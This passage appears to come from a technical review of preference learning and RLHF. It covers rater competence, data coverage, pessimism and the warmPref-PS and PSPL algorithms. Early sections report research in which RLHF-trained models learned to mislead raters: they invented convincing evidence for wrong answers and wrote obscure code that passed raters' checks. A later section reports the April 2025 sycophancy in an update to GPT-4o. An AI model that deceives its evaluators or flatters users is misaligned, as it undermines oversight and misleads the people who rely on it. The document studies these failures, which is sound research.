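| APPS | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on APPS, while the models' accuracy barely improved. The trained QuALITY model invented evidence that was more believable and argued more coherently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that often passed every test the raters thought of.

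Wen and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations. Raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and never saw a question twice. The researchers counted false approvals only on questions that both versions got wrong, so the trained model's mistakes were not on harder questions than the untrained model's. Raters put no less effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. When the researchers trained models to be correct instead, the wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

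However, the rewards may have been worse than any a developer would normally use. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that training on QuALITY had cut each story off after 482 tokens, when the average passage has about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story at all. The policy could not learn which answer was right, and the reward could not favour that answer, so the policy could learn little except how to sound convincing.

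Chandna and colleagues repeated the QuALITY training with the general reward, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full story and used a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before it answered. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they again shortened the stories for the policy and withheld them from the reward model, the newer model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human raters, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing.

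Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply included in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argued that many developers cut off long texts to save computing power, and said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to read it. The second argument is partly reasonable, but this reward model could not look up a quotation, as even a hurried rater can.

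The study is therefore good evidence about what happens when a reward carries almost no information about correctness, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect. The APPS result is more robust, since the text limits cut off only about a third of the programming problems, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if the technical flaws explained most of it. But the APPS reward was based on two easy tests, and a developer could improve it by adding harder ones.

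### Whether newer models are harder to check

Later work suggests that the problem persists, although the evidence is less direct. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model's explanations help a rater decide whether its answer is correct. The score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so a rater can't do well by accepting everything. It also gives equal weight to answers that are easy to judge without an explanation and those that are hard to judge without one. A score of 0.5 is chance level. Most of the raters were language models.

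Two open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, became much more accurate over the stages of training, by as much as 56 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems, but their explanations did not consistently become more useful for checking answers. On those problems, the explanations were most useful after the models had learned from example answers, and less useful after direct preference optimisation (DPO). The decline was concentrated on wrong answers. Before DPO, raters who saw an explanation caught 71.7% of the wrong Tulu answers that raters had accepted before seeing one. After DPO, they caught 60.2%.

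Zhu and colleagues also compared seven models, including larger ones such as Qwen3 and Grok-4. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, again mainly because raters missed more of those models' errors.

These results could also arise because a more accurate model makes its remaining mistakes on harder questions, where errors are more difficult to spot whatever the explanation looks like. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only questions that both versions got wrong. Zhu and colleagues' score accounts for difficulty only roughly, by separating the answers that raters judged correctly without an explanation from those they did not.

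A lower score also doesn't mean that people will accept more wrong answers in total. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, while the share of its errors that readers miss rises from 30% to 40%. Undetected errors then fall from 15% of all answers to 8%. The better model is safer for the person reading its answers, but the ratings are less informative for a developer who wants to use them to correct the remaining errors.

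The human evidence is limited. Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without an explanation and 80.9% of the time with one. The difference is small, and the study was not designed to compare models before and after preference training.

New information helped raters, but changing how explanations were written did not reliably do so. In mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare each explanation with other attempts at the same problem and point out where they disagreed, which raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.08. That method did not work reliably for factual questions, but having a stronger model check each claim did. Neither clearer structure nor simpler language consistently improved the scores, and hedging the answers a model was least sure of did little. Raters who lack knowledge or time need help with checking,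 which better presentation doesn't provide.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt to reduce it. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

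The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

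A signal that looks harmless at one weight could plausibly reverse the direction of training at a slightly higher one. As an invented example, suppose the main reward scores a correcting answer 1 above an agreeing one, while user ratings score the agreeing answer 2 above. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the combined reward favours correction by 0.1. At 40%, it favours agreement by 0.2. With κ = 5 and a starting policy that gives both answers equally often, training would result in agreement in 38% of answers at the lower weight and 73% at the higher.

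Before the release, most of OpenAI's own tests looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because, if users' ratings reward agreement, a model trained on those ratings will tend to agree with users and so do well in a trial of whether they like it.

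The behaviour appeared with the update, and OpenAI dealt with it by removing the update, so it is reasonable to conclude that something in the update was responsible. It is much harder to tell which changes mattered, because the rollback reversed them all at once. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". To isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, the company would have had to train and compare versions that differed only in that signal. Neither of its accounts reports such a test.

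The raters in this episode also differed from those in most research on preference data. Paid raters usually compare answers to other people's prompts, whereas ChatGPT users rate answers to their own. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, and the episode fits that conjecture. But there was no comparison group of independent raters, so the episode can't confirm that rating answers to their own prompts strengthened the users' bias.

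## Preference data that leaves out the best answers

Raters can judge only the answers they see. Offline comparisons usually involve answers from an earlier or weaker model, so the answers a good policy would give may be rare or missing in the data. Coverage is how well the answers in the data represent those a good policy would give. It depends on which answers raters compared, so it is separate from rater competence, which depends on how they chose between them.

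Suppose an expert who judges by θ compares A with B 10,000 times, while a novice with the mistaken rater's weights, ϑ = (0.5, 1.5), makes 10,000 comparisons spread over all three pairs. The expert's choices show reliably that A is 1.5 better than B, but C never appears. A developer who picks the best answer in the expert's data therefore chooses A, which is 0.5 worse than C. The novice's choices rank C first, so a developer using them picks C, even though the novice ranks A and B in the wrong order. But if the policy cannot produce an answer that is both correct and polished, training on the novice's data leads it to choose B, which is 1.5 worse than A.

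More of the same data would not help in either case, because the expert needs to see C and the novice needs a better idea of quality.

### Extrapolating to unseen answers

The form of the learned reward determines whether the expert's data contain any information about C. If every answer has its own score, any score for C fits the data equally well. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe this case as a network in which each comparison links two answers. Answers can be scored on a common scale only if a chain of comparisons connects them, and no chain connects C to A or B.

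A reward that is linear in the features can do better, because the same weights score every answer. But comparisons of A with B show only that the weight on correctness exceeds the weight on polish by 1.5. Weights of (2, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) predict those comparisons equally well, yet the first pair puts C 0.5 above A and the second puts it 0.5 below. A developer who broke the tie by choosing the smallest weights would get (0.75, −0.75) and wrongly prefer A to C.

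If the expert compares A and B separately with X, an answer that is neither correct nor polished, the fit recovers both weights. It then gives C a score of 2.5, which is C's true reward, although no rater has seen C.

Extrapolation also extends a rater's mistakes to new answers. The novice's choices in the same comparisons produce the weights (0.5, 1.5). Suppose the policy could also write a lavish answer, which is wrong but has twice the polish of B. Its true reward is only 1, but its learned reward is 3. The learned reward therefore ranks it first, ahead of C at 2, even though the novice never judged a lavish answer.

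DPO has a related problem: if the data contain only A and B, its loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A policy that gives A 82% and B 18% has the same loss as one that gives A 8.2%, B 1.8% and some unseen answer the remaining 90%. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that DPO can fail in this way when the data cover only some of the possible answers. Standard RLHF is safer because it calculates the KL penalty on the policy's own outputs, which keeps the policy to answers the starting policy could produce.

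### Measuring coverage

Researchers measure coverage with a concentrability coefficient. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, define the classic version as the largest ratio between how often a policy produces something and how often it appears in the data:

Γ = max over y of π(y) / μ(y)

Here π(y) is the policy's probability of producing output y, and μ(y) is y's share of the data. Suppose answer A makes up 50% of the data, B 40% and C 10%.

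| Policy | Γ |
|---|---|
| Always A | 2 |
| A and C equally often | 5 |
| Always C | 10 |

The error in estimating a policy's reward is at most proportional to √(Γ/n), where n is the amount of data. A developer therefore needs five times as much data to evaluate "always C" as "always A" with the same error bound. If C never appears in the data, Γ is infinite for "always C".

This version ignores extrapolation. For a linear reward, a better measure asks whether the comparisons vary in the features that matter. Write u for the difference in features between the two answers in a comparison, and Σ for the average of uuᵀ over the data. If z is the difference in features between the target answer and a reference answer, then

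Γ = zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z

Zhu and colleagues use the square root of this quantity. If C is the target and A is the reference, z = (0, 1). When half of the comparisons pair A with X and half pair B with X, both diagonal entries of Σ are ½ and Γ is 2. When only a tenth pair B with X, few comparisons isolate polish and Γ rises to 10. When raters compare only A with B, Γ is infinite, which matches the tie between weights described above.

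The reference answer matters because comparisons provide information only about differences between answers. Zhu and colleagues give an example with the same features as A and C, where both answers are correct, so comparing them provides no information about the weight on correctness. The coefficient for C is infinite when measured from zero but 1 when measured from A, and the choice between A and C depends only on polish.

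Neither version of Γ depends on the rater, so its value would be the same for the novice and the expert if they compared the same pairs.

### Pessimism and its cost

Rarely seen answers can also do harm when the learned reward overrates them. Suppose raters who know θ compare A with B 1,000 times and compare X, the worst of the three answers, with B once. Each answer has a separate score. X has a 38% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest score the fit allows, and a policy that maximises the learned reward produces X. Another thousand comparisons of A with B would not correct X's score.

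Zhu and colleagues prove that more data does not always fix such failures. They construct a problem with four possible answers in which a policy that picks the answer with the highest maximum-likelihood score loses at least 0.1 on average, whatever the dataset size n. In the same problem, a pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

A pessimistic learner ranks each answer by the lower end of its confidence interval instead of by its estimated score, which penalises answers with little data. If the intervals are valid, the chosen answer's true reward is at least the lower end of its interval. Because the learner picks the answer with the highest lower end, that value is at least as high as the best answer's lower end. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best answer's true reward and the lower end of its interval. The learner needs good data on the best answer,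 but not on every answer that might score well by luck.

A pessimistic learner can miss the best answer when that answer is rare in the data. Suppose the best answer, C, beats A in 6 of 10 comparisons. The estimated gap is 0.41 in C's favour, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.86 to 1.67, so the learner stays with A. If C won at its expected rate of 62%, raters would have to compare the two about 65 times before the lower end of the interval rose above zero. If the data contain no comparisons with C, and the learner has no features to extrapolate from, it never chooses C. As Jiang and Xie explain, its guarantee then holds only relative to the best policy that the data cover.

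*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows that a pessimistic learner can choose the worse of two actions even when it has the true reward. One action succeeds 80% of the time and the other 40%. The learner estimates 50% for both, with an uncertainty margin of 40 percentage points for the better action and 10 for the other. It compares their worst cases, 10% and 40%, and picks the worse action.

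Exact confidence intervals are impractical for neural reward models. Zhu and colleagues suggest the KL penalty as a substitute, since it usually keeps the policy near the answers in the data. Neither approach protects against a mistaken rater. After 10,000 comparisons by the novice, the interval around B's score is narrow but centred on the wrong value.

### Worse data require more preferences

Pace and colleagues study how to learn a policy from a fixed record of trajectories when the learner cannot try out actions itself, as in intensive care. The record contains no rewards, but the learner can ask a rater which of two trajectories is better. The aim is to find a good policy with as few questions as possible.

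The learner uses the record to estimate how actions change the situation, and the preferences to estimate what counts as good. When the rater is asked about recorded trajectories, the bound on the final loss is the sum of two errors, one from each estimate. Each error is proportional to a concentrability coefficient and inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data used for that estimate. The coefficients tend to be larger when a worse policy produced the record. If the coefficient for the reward doubles, the rater must answer four times as many questions to keep that part of the bound the same.

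Pace and colleagues propose Sim-OPRL, which instead asks about trajectories simulated with the learned model of the environment. It picks policies that could still be the best and whose comparison is most uncertain, while avoiding situations that the record covers poorly. This removes the coefficient for the reward, but a poor record still requires extra questions. If the developer will accept a loss of δ, and errors in the environment model already account for δ₀ of it, the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/(δ − δ₀)². With δ = 20, raising δ₀ from 10 to 15 quadruples the number. At δ₀ = 20, no number of questions is guaranteed to be enough.

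The table gives the number of preferences each method needed, averaged over six runs, to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. The method for recorded trajectories chose the pairs whose outcome was most uncertain, and the online method could act in the real environment.

| Task | Recorded trajectories | Simulated trajectories | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
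| MiniGrid (four rooms) | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

All of these tasks, including the medical one, are simulations. On a smaller problem, Pace and colleagues also varied the policy that produced the recorded data. Both offline approaches generally needed more preferences as that policy got worse, and a similar test on HalfCheetah supported this. The exception was data produced entirely by the optimal policy, because it lacked the variety needed to learn the reward. Good coverage for preference learning therefore includes some worse answers for raters to reject.

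The extra questions do not reflect worse raters. The analysis assumes that every choice follows the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward.

### When comparisons of whole trajectories are enough

A comparison of two trajectories does not single out a step, so offline learning might seem to require data that contain the complete best trajectory. That would be a severe requirement. In a task with ten steps and two actions at each, a policy that acts at random takes the best action half the time at each step but produces the best complete trajectory only once in 1,024 attempts, so Γ is 2 for single steps and 1,024 for whole trajectories.

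Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that coverage of single steps can be enough. Their pessimistic algorithm fits a reward for each step such that the totals explain the raters' choices. With T steps, each worth between 0 and 1, the main part of its loss is at most proportional to

T² × √(Γ/n)

where Γ is the largest single-step ratio and n the number of comparisons. For a fixed loss, n grows with T⁴, so a task twice as long requires 16 times as many comparisons. It requires only four times as many if the developer accepts the same loss as a share of the maximum reward.

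Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can avoid the T⁴ growth when raters give each trajectory a numerical score. Their hard case has Γ no greater than 2 and no uncertainty about what the actions do. The corresponding lower bound grows with T³ when the algorithm sees a reward at every step. For comparisons, they prove only that the algorithm achieves the same main rate, multiplied by constants that depend on how informative the choices are. Those constants could matter in long tasks, because a rater will almost always choose the better trajectory whether the gap is 5 or 10, so the choices reveal little about its size.

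The result relies on a trajectory's value being the sum of its steps' values. A mathematical proof is different, because one invalid step can make it worthless. Ren and Xie show that when a trajectory has value only if every step succeeds, the number of trajectories needed to learn from success labels can double with each added step. Under their bound, a learner needs at least 256 trajectories for 10 steps and about 262,000 for 20 to bring the expected loss below one eighth, even though Γ is at most 2. Nearly all the recorded attempts fail, and a failure does not show which step went wrong. They prove this only for labels, but a comparison of two failures seems no more informative.

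Some other objectives remain manageable if differences between step rewards can still be detected in the final outcome and in the calculations that pass value from later steps to earlier ones. The developer must also know the rule that combines the steps, and the true reward must be among those the algorithm considers.

### Adding online exploration

If C is missing from the data and the features don't link it to anything there, somebody has to judge it. Sampling from the current policy may be enough to produce it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO when raters judge a fresh batch of the policy's own answers after each update. A slightly better policy produces good answers more often, which makes the next batch more informative.

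In the linear setting, reaching an error of δ in the policy's weights can require about Γ/δ² comparisons if all the answers come from the starting policy. Fresh batches reduce this to roughly the larger of R²/δ² and Γ × ln(R/δ), where R is an upper limit on the distance between the ideal weights and the starting ones. With Γ = 1,000, R = 5 and δ = 0.1, the number of comparisons falls from 100,000 to about 3,900, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. But the first batch still requires around Γ comparisons, so a policy that almost never produces a good answer will improve slowly.

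In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024), Bose, Xiong and colleagues describe hybrid preference optimisation (HPO), a method that aims to use online comparisons only where the offline data fall short. In each round, a rater compares an answer from the current policy with one from a second policy based on earlier rounds. The algorithm adds this comparison to those from previous rounds, mixes in a random sample of offline pairs and updates the policy with the DPO loss. An extra term encourages exploration by lowering the probability of answers that the second policy already produces.

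If the reward depends on d features, any method that uses only n offline comparisons, or only n online ones, has a worst-case loss of at least about √(d²/n). For HPO with m online comparisons and a similar number of offline draws, Bose and colleagues prove an upper bound proportional to √(d × d′/m), where d′ is the number of directions in feature space that the offline data cover poorly. In the running example, d is 2 and d′ is 1, because comparing A with B gives information about the difference between the two weights but not their sum. With d = 100 and d′ = 10, the HPO bound matches the online-only bound with a tenth as many online comparisons, ignoring constant factors.

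The bound can hold even when the offline data contains nothing the best policy would do, but it assumes that the developer's class of policies includes the best one, that no policy in the class strays too far from the starting policy, and that raters choose by the true reward. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards (about 370 for a range of 2.5), and the lower bounds for the other methods have no such factor. The comparison therefore describes how the loss grows with the number of features, but it can't predict how many ratings a real project would save.

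Combining offline and online data does not always help either. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) cites an earlier proof that, for learning from numerical rewards, combining them has no advantage in the worst case. The gains come when the data cover part of what the learner needs. Bose and colleagues tested HPO on an artificial problem with 500 possible answers and 500 offline pairs. Offline methods did poorly on those pairs, but HPO used them to reach a smaller loss than purely online methods with the same total number of comparisons. They did not test HPO on a language model.

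Kim and colleagues propose another combination, in which half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed set of answers, chosen in advance so that together they vary in every relevant feature. In theory, two rounds are enough and the bound no longer depends on Γ. But the developer must know the features and calculate a suitable set of answers for every prompt.

### What new samples can repair

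New samples fill gaps in coverage, and they also help when the rater is hesitant. Once the policy produces C, a rater who knows θ but has a β of 0.2 can correctly show that C beats A, but it takes about 1,500 comparisons, compared with about 65 at β = 1.

A mistaken rater repeats the same mistake in new judgements. Kim and colleagues assume that the rater judges by the true preferences, and note that otherwise the policy converges to the rater's own preferences. Bose and colleagues make the same assumption, so neither guarantee applies to a novice rater.

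Exploration can even make the policy worse when the novice is the judge. Suppose the policy has settled on C and then samples the lavish answer. At β = 1, the novice prefers the lavish answer to C 73% of the time. Enough training on those choices moves the policy from C, which has a true reward of 2.5, to the lavish answer, which has a true reward of 1.

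## Two algorithms that model rater competence and then learn online

A learner that takes the novice's choices at face value will also prefer the lavish answer. It could instead treat the choices as evidence about the novice's weights ϑ, and then estimate how much ϑ reveals about θ. Two algorithms do this, starting from offline comparisons and then learning online. The older one, warmPref-PS (2024), is for bandit problems. PSPL, which Agnihotri and colleagues presented at AISTATS 2026, is for trajectories. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri's 2025 doctoral dissertation, covers both.

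### Exploring by random draws

Both algorithms use posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling. The learner keeps a probability distribution over θ. In each round it draws a value at random from this distribution, acts as if that value were correct, observes the feedback and updates the distribution.

Suppose correctness has a known weight of 2, but the weight on polish is uncertain and the learner models it as a normal distribution with mean −0.2 and standard deviation 0.5. Answers A and C are both correct, so C is better if the weight on polish is positive. A learner that relied on its best estimate would always produce A and never find out that C is better. With posterior sampling, the learner draws a positive weight, and so produces C, 34% of the time at first. If each score has noise with variance 1, the learner chooses C 66% of the time after four scores that average C's true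 reward of 2.5, and 97% of the time after 20.

The main alternative to posterior sampling is optimism, in which the learner finds every value of θ compatible with the data and acts on the most favourable one. Agnihotri avoids optimism because constructing and searching these sets of values takes too much computation. Posterior sampling also tends to perform better in practice.

### How warmPref-PS combines choices and scores

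warmPref-PS begins with a normal distribution over θ and updates it using the offline comparisons. It then goes online. In each round it draws a θ, produces the answer that scores highest under that draw, and receives a numerical score, which is the answer's true reward plus noise.

The exact updated distribution has no convenient formula, because the choice probabilities are logistic and the starting distribution is normal. The practical version of the algorithm therefore works with a loss in three parts, whose sum is smallest at the most probable values of θ and ϑ:

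L₁ = ½ Σ (score − θ·x)²

L₂ = −Σ ln σ(β × ϑ·(w − l))

L₃ = (λ²/2)‖θ − ϑ‖² + ½(θ − μ)ᵀV⁻¹(θ − μ)

L₁ covers the online scores, where x lists the features of the answer produced. L₂ covers the offline comparisons, where w and l are the features of the chosen and rejected answers. It is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, except that it fits the rater's weights ϑ instead of θ. L₃ holds the prior assumptions. Its first term connects θ to ϑ and follows from assuming that ϑ is drawn from a normal distribution around θ with variance 1/λ². Its second term keeps θ near the centre μ of the starting distribution, whose spread is V.

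That first term acts like a spring between θ and ϑ, and a larger λ makes the spring stiffer. Suppose the offline data are extensive enough to determine ϑ exactly, and the starting distribution is too broad to matter. The learner then collects m online scores for answer B, whose only feature is polish. If these scores average s, and the rater's own weight on polish is ϑ, the loss is smallest when the estimated true weight is

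(m × s + λ² × ϑ) / (m + λ²)

The rater's estimate therefore counts the same as λ² online scores. The mistaken rater gives polish a weight of 1.5, when the true weight is 0.5. If the learner assumes that λ = 2, this rater's estimate counts as four scores. After four online scores that average 0.5, the learner's estimate is 1.0, and after 36 it is 0.6.

Smaller datasets count for less. If p is the rater's chance of choosing C over A, then n comparisons of these answers are worth about 1/(1/(nβ²p(1 − p)) + 1/λ²) scores. The table applies this approximation to the mistaken rater, with λ = 2.

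| Comparisons of A with C | Worth in online scores, β = 1 | Worth in online scores, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The rater's deliberateness determines how quickly the comparisons gain weight, and the rater's knowledgeability limits how much weight they can have. A learner that assumed ϑ = θ would have no such limit, and would treat 1,000 comparisons at β = 1 as 149 scores and 10,000 as 1,490, even though the rater might be wrong.

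### Turning a best fit into a random draw

Posterior sampling needs random draws, but minimising the loss gives a single best estimate. The practical version therefore adds noise to the loss before each minimisation. It adds a random number with variance 1 to every online score, keeps each offline comparison with probability 1/2, and shifts the prior terms by random amounts. Each noisy loss has a slightly different minimum, which the learner uses as its draw.

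For the scores and the normal starting distribution, this method is exact. In the earlier example the starting variance for polish was ¼, which gives the starting estimate the weight of four scores. After four online scores, the minimum is an average of eight equally weighted quantities, each with added noise of variance 1. Its variance is therefore 1/8, the same as that of the correct distribution. (The random shifts have to average zero for this to work. In the published formulas they are centred on μ, so the formulas are right only when μ is zero.)

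Dropping comparisons at random only approximates posterior sampling. In a large dataset, if each comparison is kept with probability q, the variance of the minimum is about (1 − q)/q times the correct variance. warmPref-PS uses coin flips, so q = ½ and the variance is right. PSPL keeps online comparisons with probability 0.75 and offline ones with probability 0.6, which Agnihotri and colleagues chose for performance. By the same calculation, these give a third and two thirds of the correct variance, so PSPL's draws vary less than true posterior samples and it explores less.

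### How PSPL learns from trajectories

For trajectories, PSPL also keeps a distribution over the probability that each action in each situation leads to each possible next situation. It updates this distribution by counting the transitions in the recorded trajectories, regardless of which trajectories the rater preferred.

In each online episode, PSPL samples two models of the task, each with its own reward weights and its own predictions of what actions do. It computes the best policy for each model and runs both policies, and the rater then chooses the better of the two trajectories. When learning ends, PSPL returns the best policy for its most probable model.

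Drawing two models focuses the comparisons on whatever is still uncertain. In the earlier example, where a drawn weight on polish was positive 34% of the time, two independent draws disagree about A and C in 45% of rounds. Once 97% of draws favour C, they disagree in only 6% of rounds, so the rater spends little time on a settled question. Agnihotri and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough run, PSPL keeps trying every action in every situation it can reach.

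| | warmPref-PS | PSPL |
|---|---|---|
| Offline data | Comparisons of single answers | Comparisons of trajectories |
| Drawn in each round | One set of reward weights | Two sets of weights, each with a model of the environment |
| Online feedback | A numerical score for one answer | The rater's choice between two trajectories |
| Weights behind that feedback | θ | ϑ |
| Quantity to minimise | Cumulative regret | Simple regret |

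The two algorithms receive different online feedback, so their losses differ. In warmPref-PS, every online score affects the estimate of θ directly through L₁. In PSPL, L₁ contains further comparisons by the rater and the observed effects of actions, and θ appears only in L₃. The learner therefore learns about ϑ from all the rater's choices, offline and online, and these choices affect θ only through the spring that connects it to ϑ. This raises the question of whether asking the same rater can ever remove the regret.

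warmPref-PS assumes that online scores equal the true reward plus random noise. That may be false when, as is common, a reward model trained on offline comparisons supplies them. *Learning Across the Gap* (2025) studies the same combination of offline preferences and online scores, as well as the reverse, in a framework that allows the two sources of data to differ.

### How many comparisons reveal the best answer?

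One theorem for warmPref-PS gives the number of offline comparisons that identify the best answer with probability at least 1 − ε. It assumes that λ is infinite, so that the rater knows θ exactly. For two equally plausible answers whose true rewards differ by a gap g, the formula is

n > ln(1/ε − 1) / (β × g)

The formula can give too few comparisons. The gap between A and B is 1.5, so with β = 0.2 and ε = 0.05 the formula gives 9.8, or about ten comparisons for 95% certainty. But a rater with that β picks A only 57% of the time, and the majority of ten such choices, with ties broken at random, is right only 68% of the time.

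The proof mistakenly calculates the probability of the data as if all n comparisons had gone to the same answer. When choices are mixed, a win for one answer cancels a win for the other, so the formula gives the necessary lead (net wins) rather than the total number of comparisons. This rater adds an average of only 0.149 to A's lead per comparison, so the expected lead reaches 9.8 after about 66 comparisons. Even then, the majority is right only about 89% of the time, because the lead varies by chance. It takes about 120 comparisons to identify A correctly 95% of the time.

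For larger numbers of answers, the theorem can greatly overstate the requirement. With K answers, all equally likely to appear in a comparison, it requires at least

K² × (ln K + (k − 1) × ln ln K) / ε

comparisons, where k is the number needed to settle the hardest pair. Suppose there are ten answers and the rater is so deliberate that one comparison settles any pair. At ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 4,600. But about 340 random comparisons would include every pair at least once with 95% probability. The difference arises because the proof uses Markov's inequality, a very general limit on how often a random quantity can greatly exceed its average.

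The assumption about λ matters more than either of these problems. At λ = 1, a rater has a 14% chance of forming an estimate that ranks B above A. If the learner has only that rater's comparisons and no prior reason to favour A, no amount of data can bring the error below 14%.

### A candidate set that doesn't shrink

The regret bound for warmPref-PS relies on a set of candidate answers that should be small and very likely to contain the best answer. If the set has s members on average and almost always contains the best one, an earlier theorem limits cumulative regret over m rounds to about √(m × s × ln s). Over 100 rounds, this limit is about 48 for ten candidates, 12 for two and zero for one. Agnihotri derives an upper limit on s, called f₂, and concludes that the main part of the regret disappears when the offline dataset is large and the rater is close to an expert.

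However, the chosen set doesn't shrink as the data grow. It contains every answer that won at least one offline comparison, plus every answer that never appeared. Suppose a perfect rater compares all pairs of answers A, B and C. A beats B, and C beats both, so the set contains A and C. Further comparisons never remove A, because one win is enough to keep it in the set. If the rater is at all hesitant, B eventually wins a comparison too, and the set then contains all three.

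The limit f₂ is wrong in some cases. As β increases, f₂ falls towards 2/m, which is 0.02 over 100 rounds. But a set that nearly always contains the best answer must have an average size of nearly one or more, so its average size cannot be 0.02.

The 2024 experiments used ten answers, 20 offline comparisons, 100 online rounds, β = 10 and λ = 100. With these settings, f₂ is 10, so every answer remains a candidate and f₂ gives no useful information. The complete regret bound is about 60, while the earlier theorem gives 48 for a learner with no offline data.

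The conclusion still holds for a perfect rater. If such a rater compares every pair, only the best answer is unbeaten, so a learner that keeps only unbeaten answers has nothing left to learn online. But the published proof doesn't show how quickly regret falls as an imperfect rater improves.

### A reversed sign in the analysis of PSPL

The proof of PSPL's bound first builds a policy from the offline data. In each situation, an action gains a point each time it appears in a preferred trajectory and loses one each time it appears in a rejected trajectory. The policy takes the action with the most points. To show that this policy is good, the proof needs a limit γ on how often the rater chooses the worse trajectory.

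As noted earlier, "worse" here means worse by the rater's own score. The proof tries to bring in the rater's knowledge by rewriting the scores in terms of θ. For a true gap g, a largest weight error e, and a limit b on the size of the feature differences, the error probability is at most

1 / (1 + exp(βg − βbe))

A larger weight error raises this limit, as it should. But the next line of the proof has a plus sign before βbe instead of a minus, and the sign stays wrong in the final statement. Agnihotri and colleagues replace e with √(2 ln(2n√d))/λ, a limit that they say the weight errors exceed with probability at most 1/n, where d is the number of features. Their final limit is

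γ = exp(−βb√(2 ln(2n√d))/λ − βg) + 1/n

where g is now the smallest gap in the data. The printed limit therefore falls as the rater knows less. The table gives its values for 1,000 comparisons of A with B at β = 1, where g is 1.5 and b is 2.

| Knowledgeability λ | Printed limit on errors | Limit with the sign corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 22% | 22% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5% | None below 100% |

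The printed limit is also too low. A rater with λ = 10 has nearly the right weights but, at β = 1, still picks the lower-scoring answer about 18% of the time. Correcting the sign makes the limit valid in this example, but it is uninformative for a rater with λ = 2.

The main theorem uses γ to calculate δ₂, the probability that the policy built from the offline data is not optimal:

δ₂ = 2 exp(−n(1 + γ)²) + exp(−(n/4)(1 − γ)³)

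For a task with S situations, a actions and T steps, the simple regret after m online episodes is then at most proportional to √(δ₂ × S² × a × T³ / m), ignoring logarithmic factors. All else equal, halving the bound takes four times as many episodes. The factor δ₂ shrinks exponentially as the offline dataset grows.

δ₂ doesn't depend on coverage. Take a task with ten situations, five actions and ten steps, each worth at most 1, so that no policy can lose more than 10. After 1,000 online episodes, the full bound (with its confidence parameter at 0.05) is about 84 × √δ₂, which says something useful only if δ₂ is below 0.014. According to the formula, 20 offline comparisons by a perfect rater are enough. But those comparisons involve only 40 trajectories, which can include at most 400 of the 500 combinations of situation, action and step. If none of them contains the best action, the points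 cannot reveal it. Agnihotri and colleagues say that poor coverage raises the bound through γ, but their formula for γ contains nothing about which situations and actions the data include.

The sign error and the missing coverage term make the bound look better for bad data, such as comparisons by a poorly informed rater who saw few good trajectories. Evidence that either algorithm works therefore has to come from experiments.

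### Tests with simulated raters

The 2024 experiments on warmPref-PS used artificial data. The default setup had ten answers with four features, 20 offline comparisons, 100 online rounds and a simulated rater with β = 10 and λ = 100. The results are averages over five runs. Cumulative regret fell as β, λ or the number of comparisons increased. As few as five comparisons by a "mediocre" rater with β = 5 cut regret by 25–50%.

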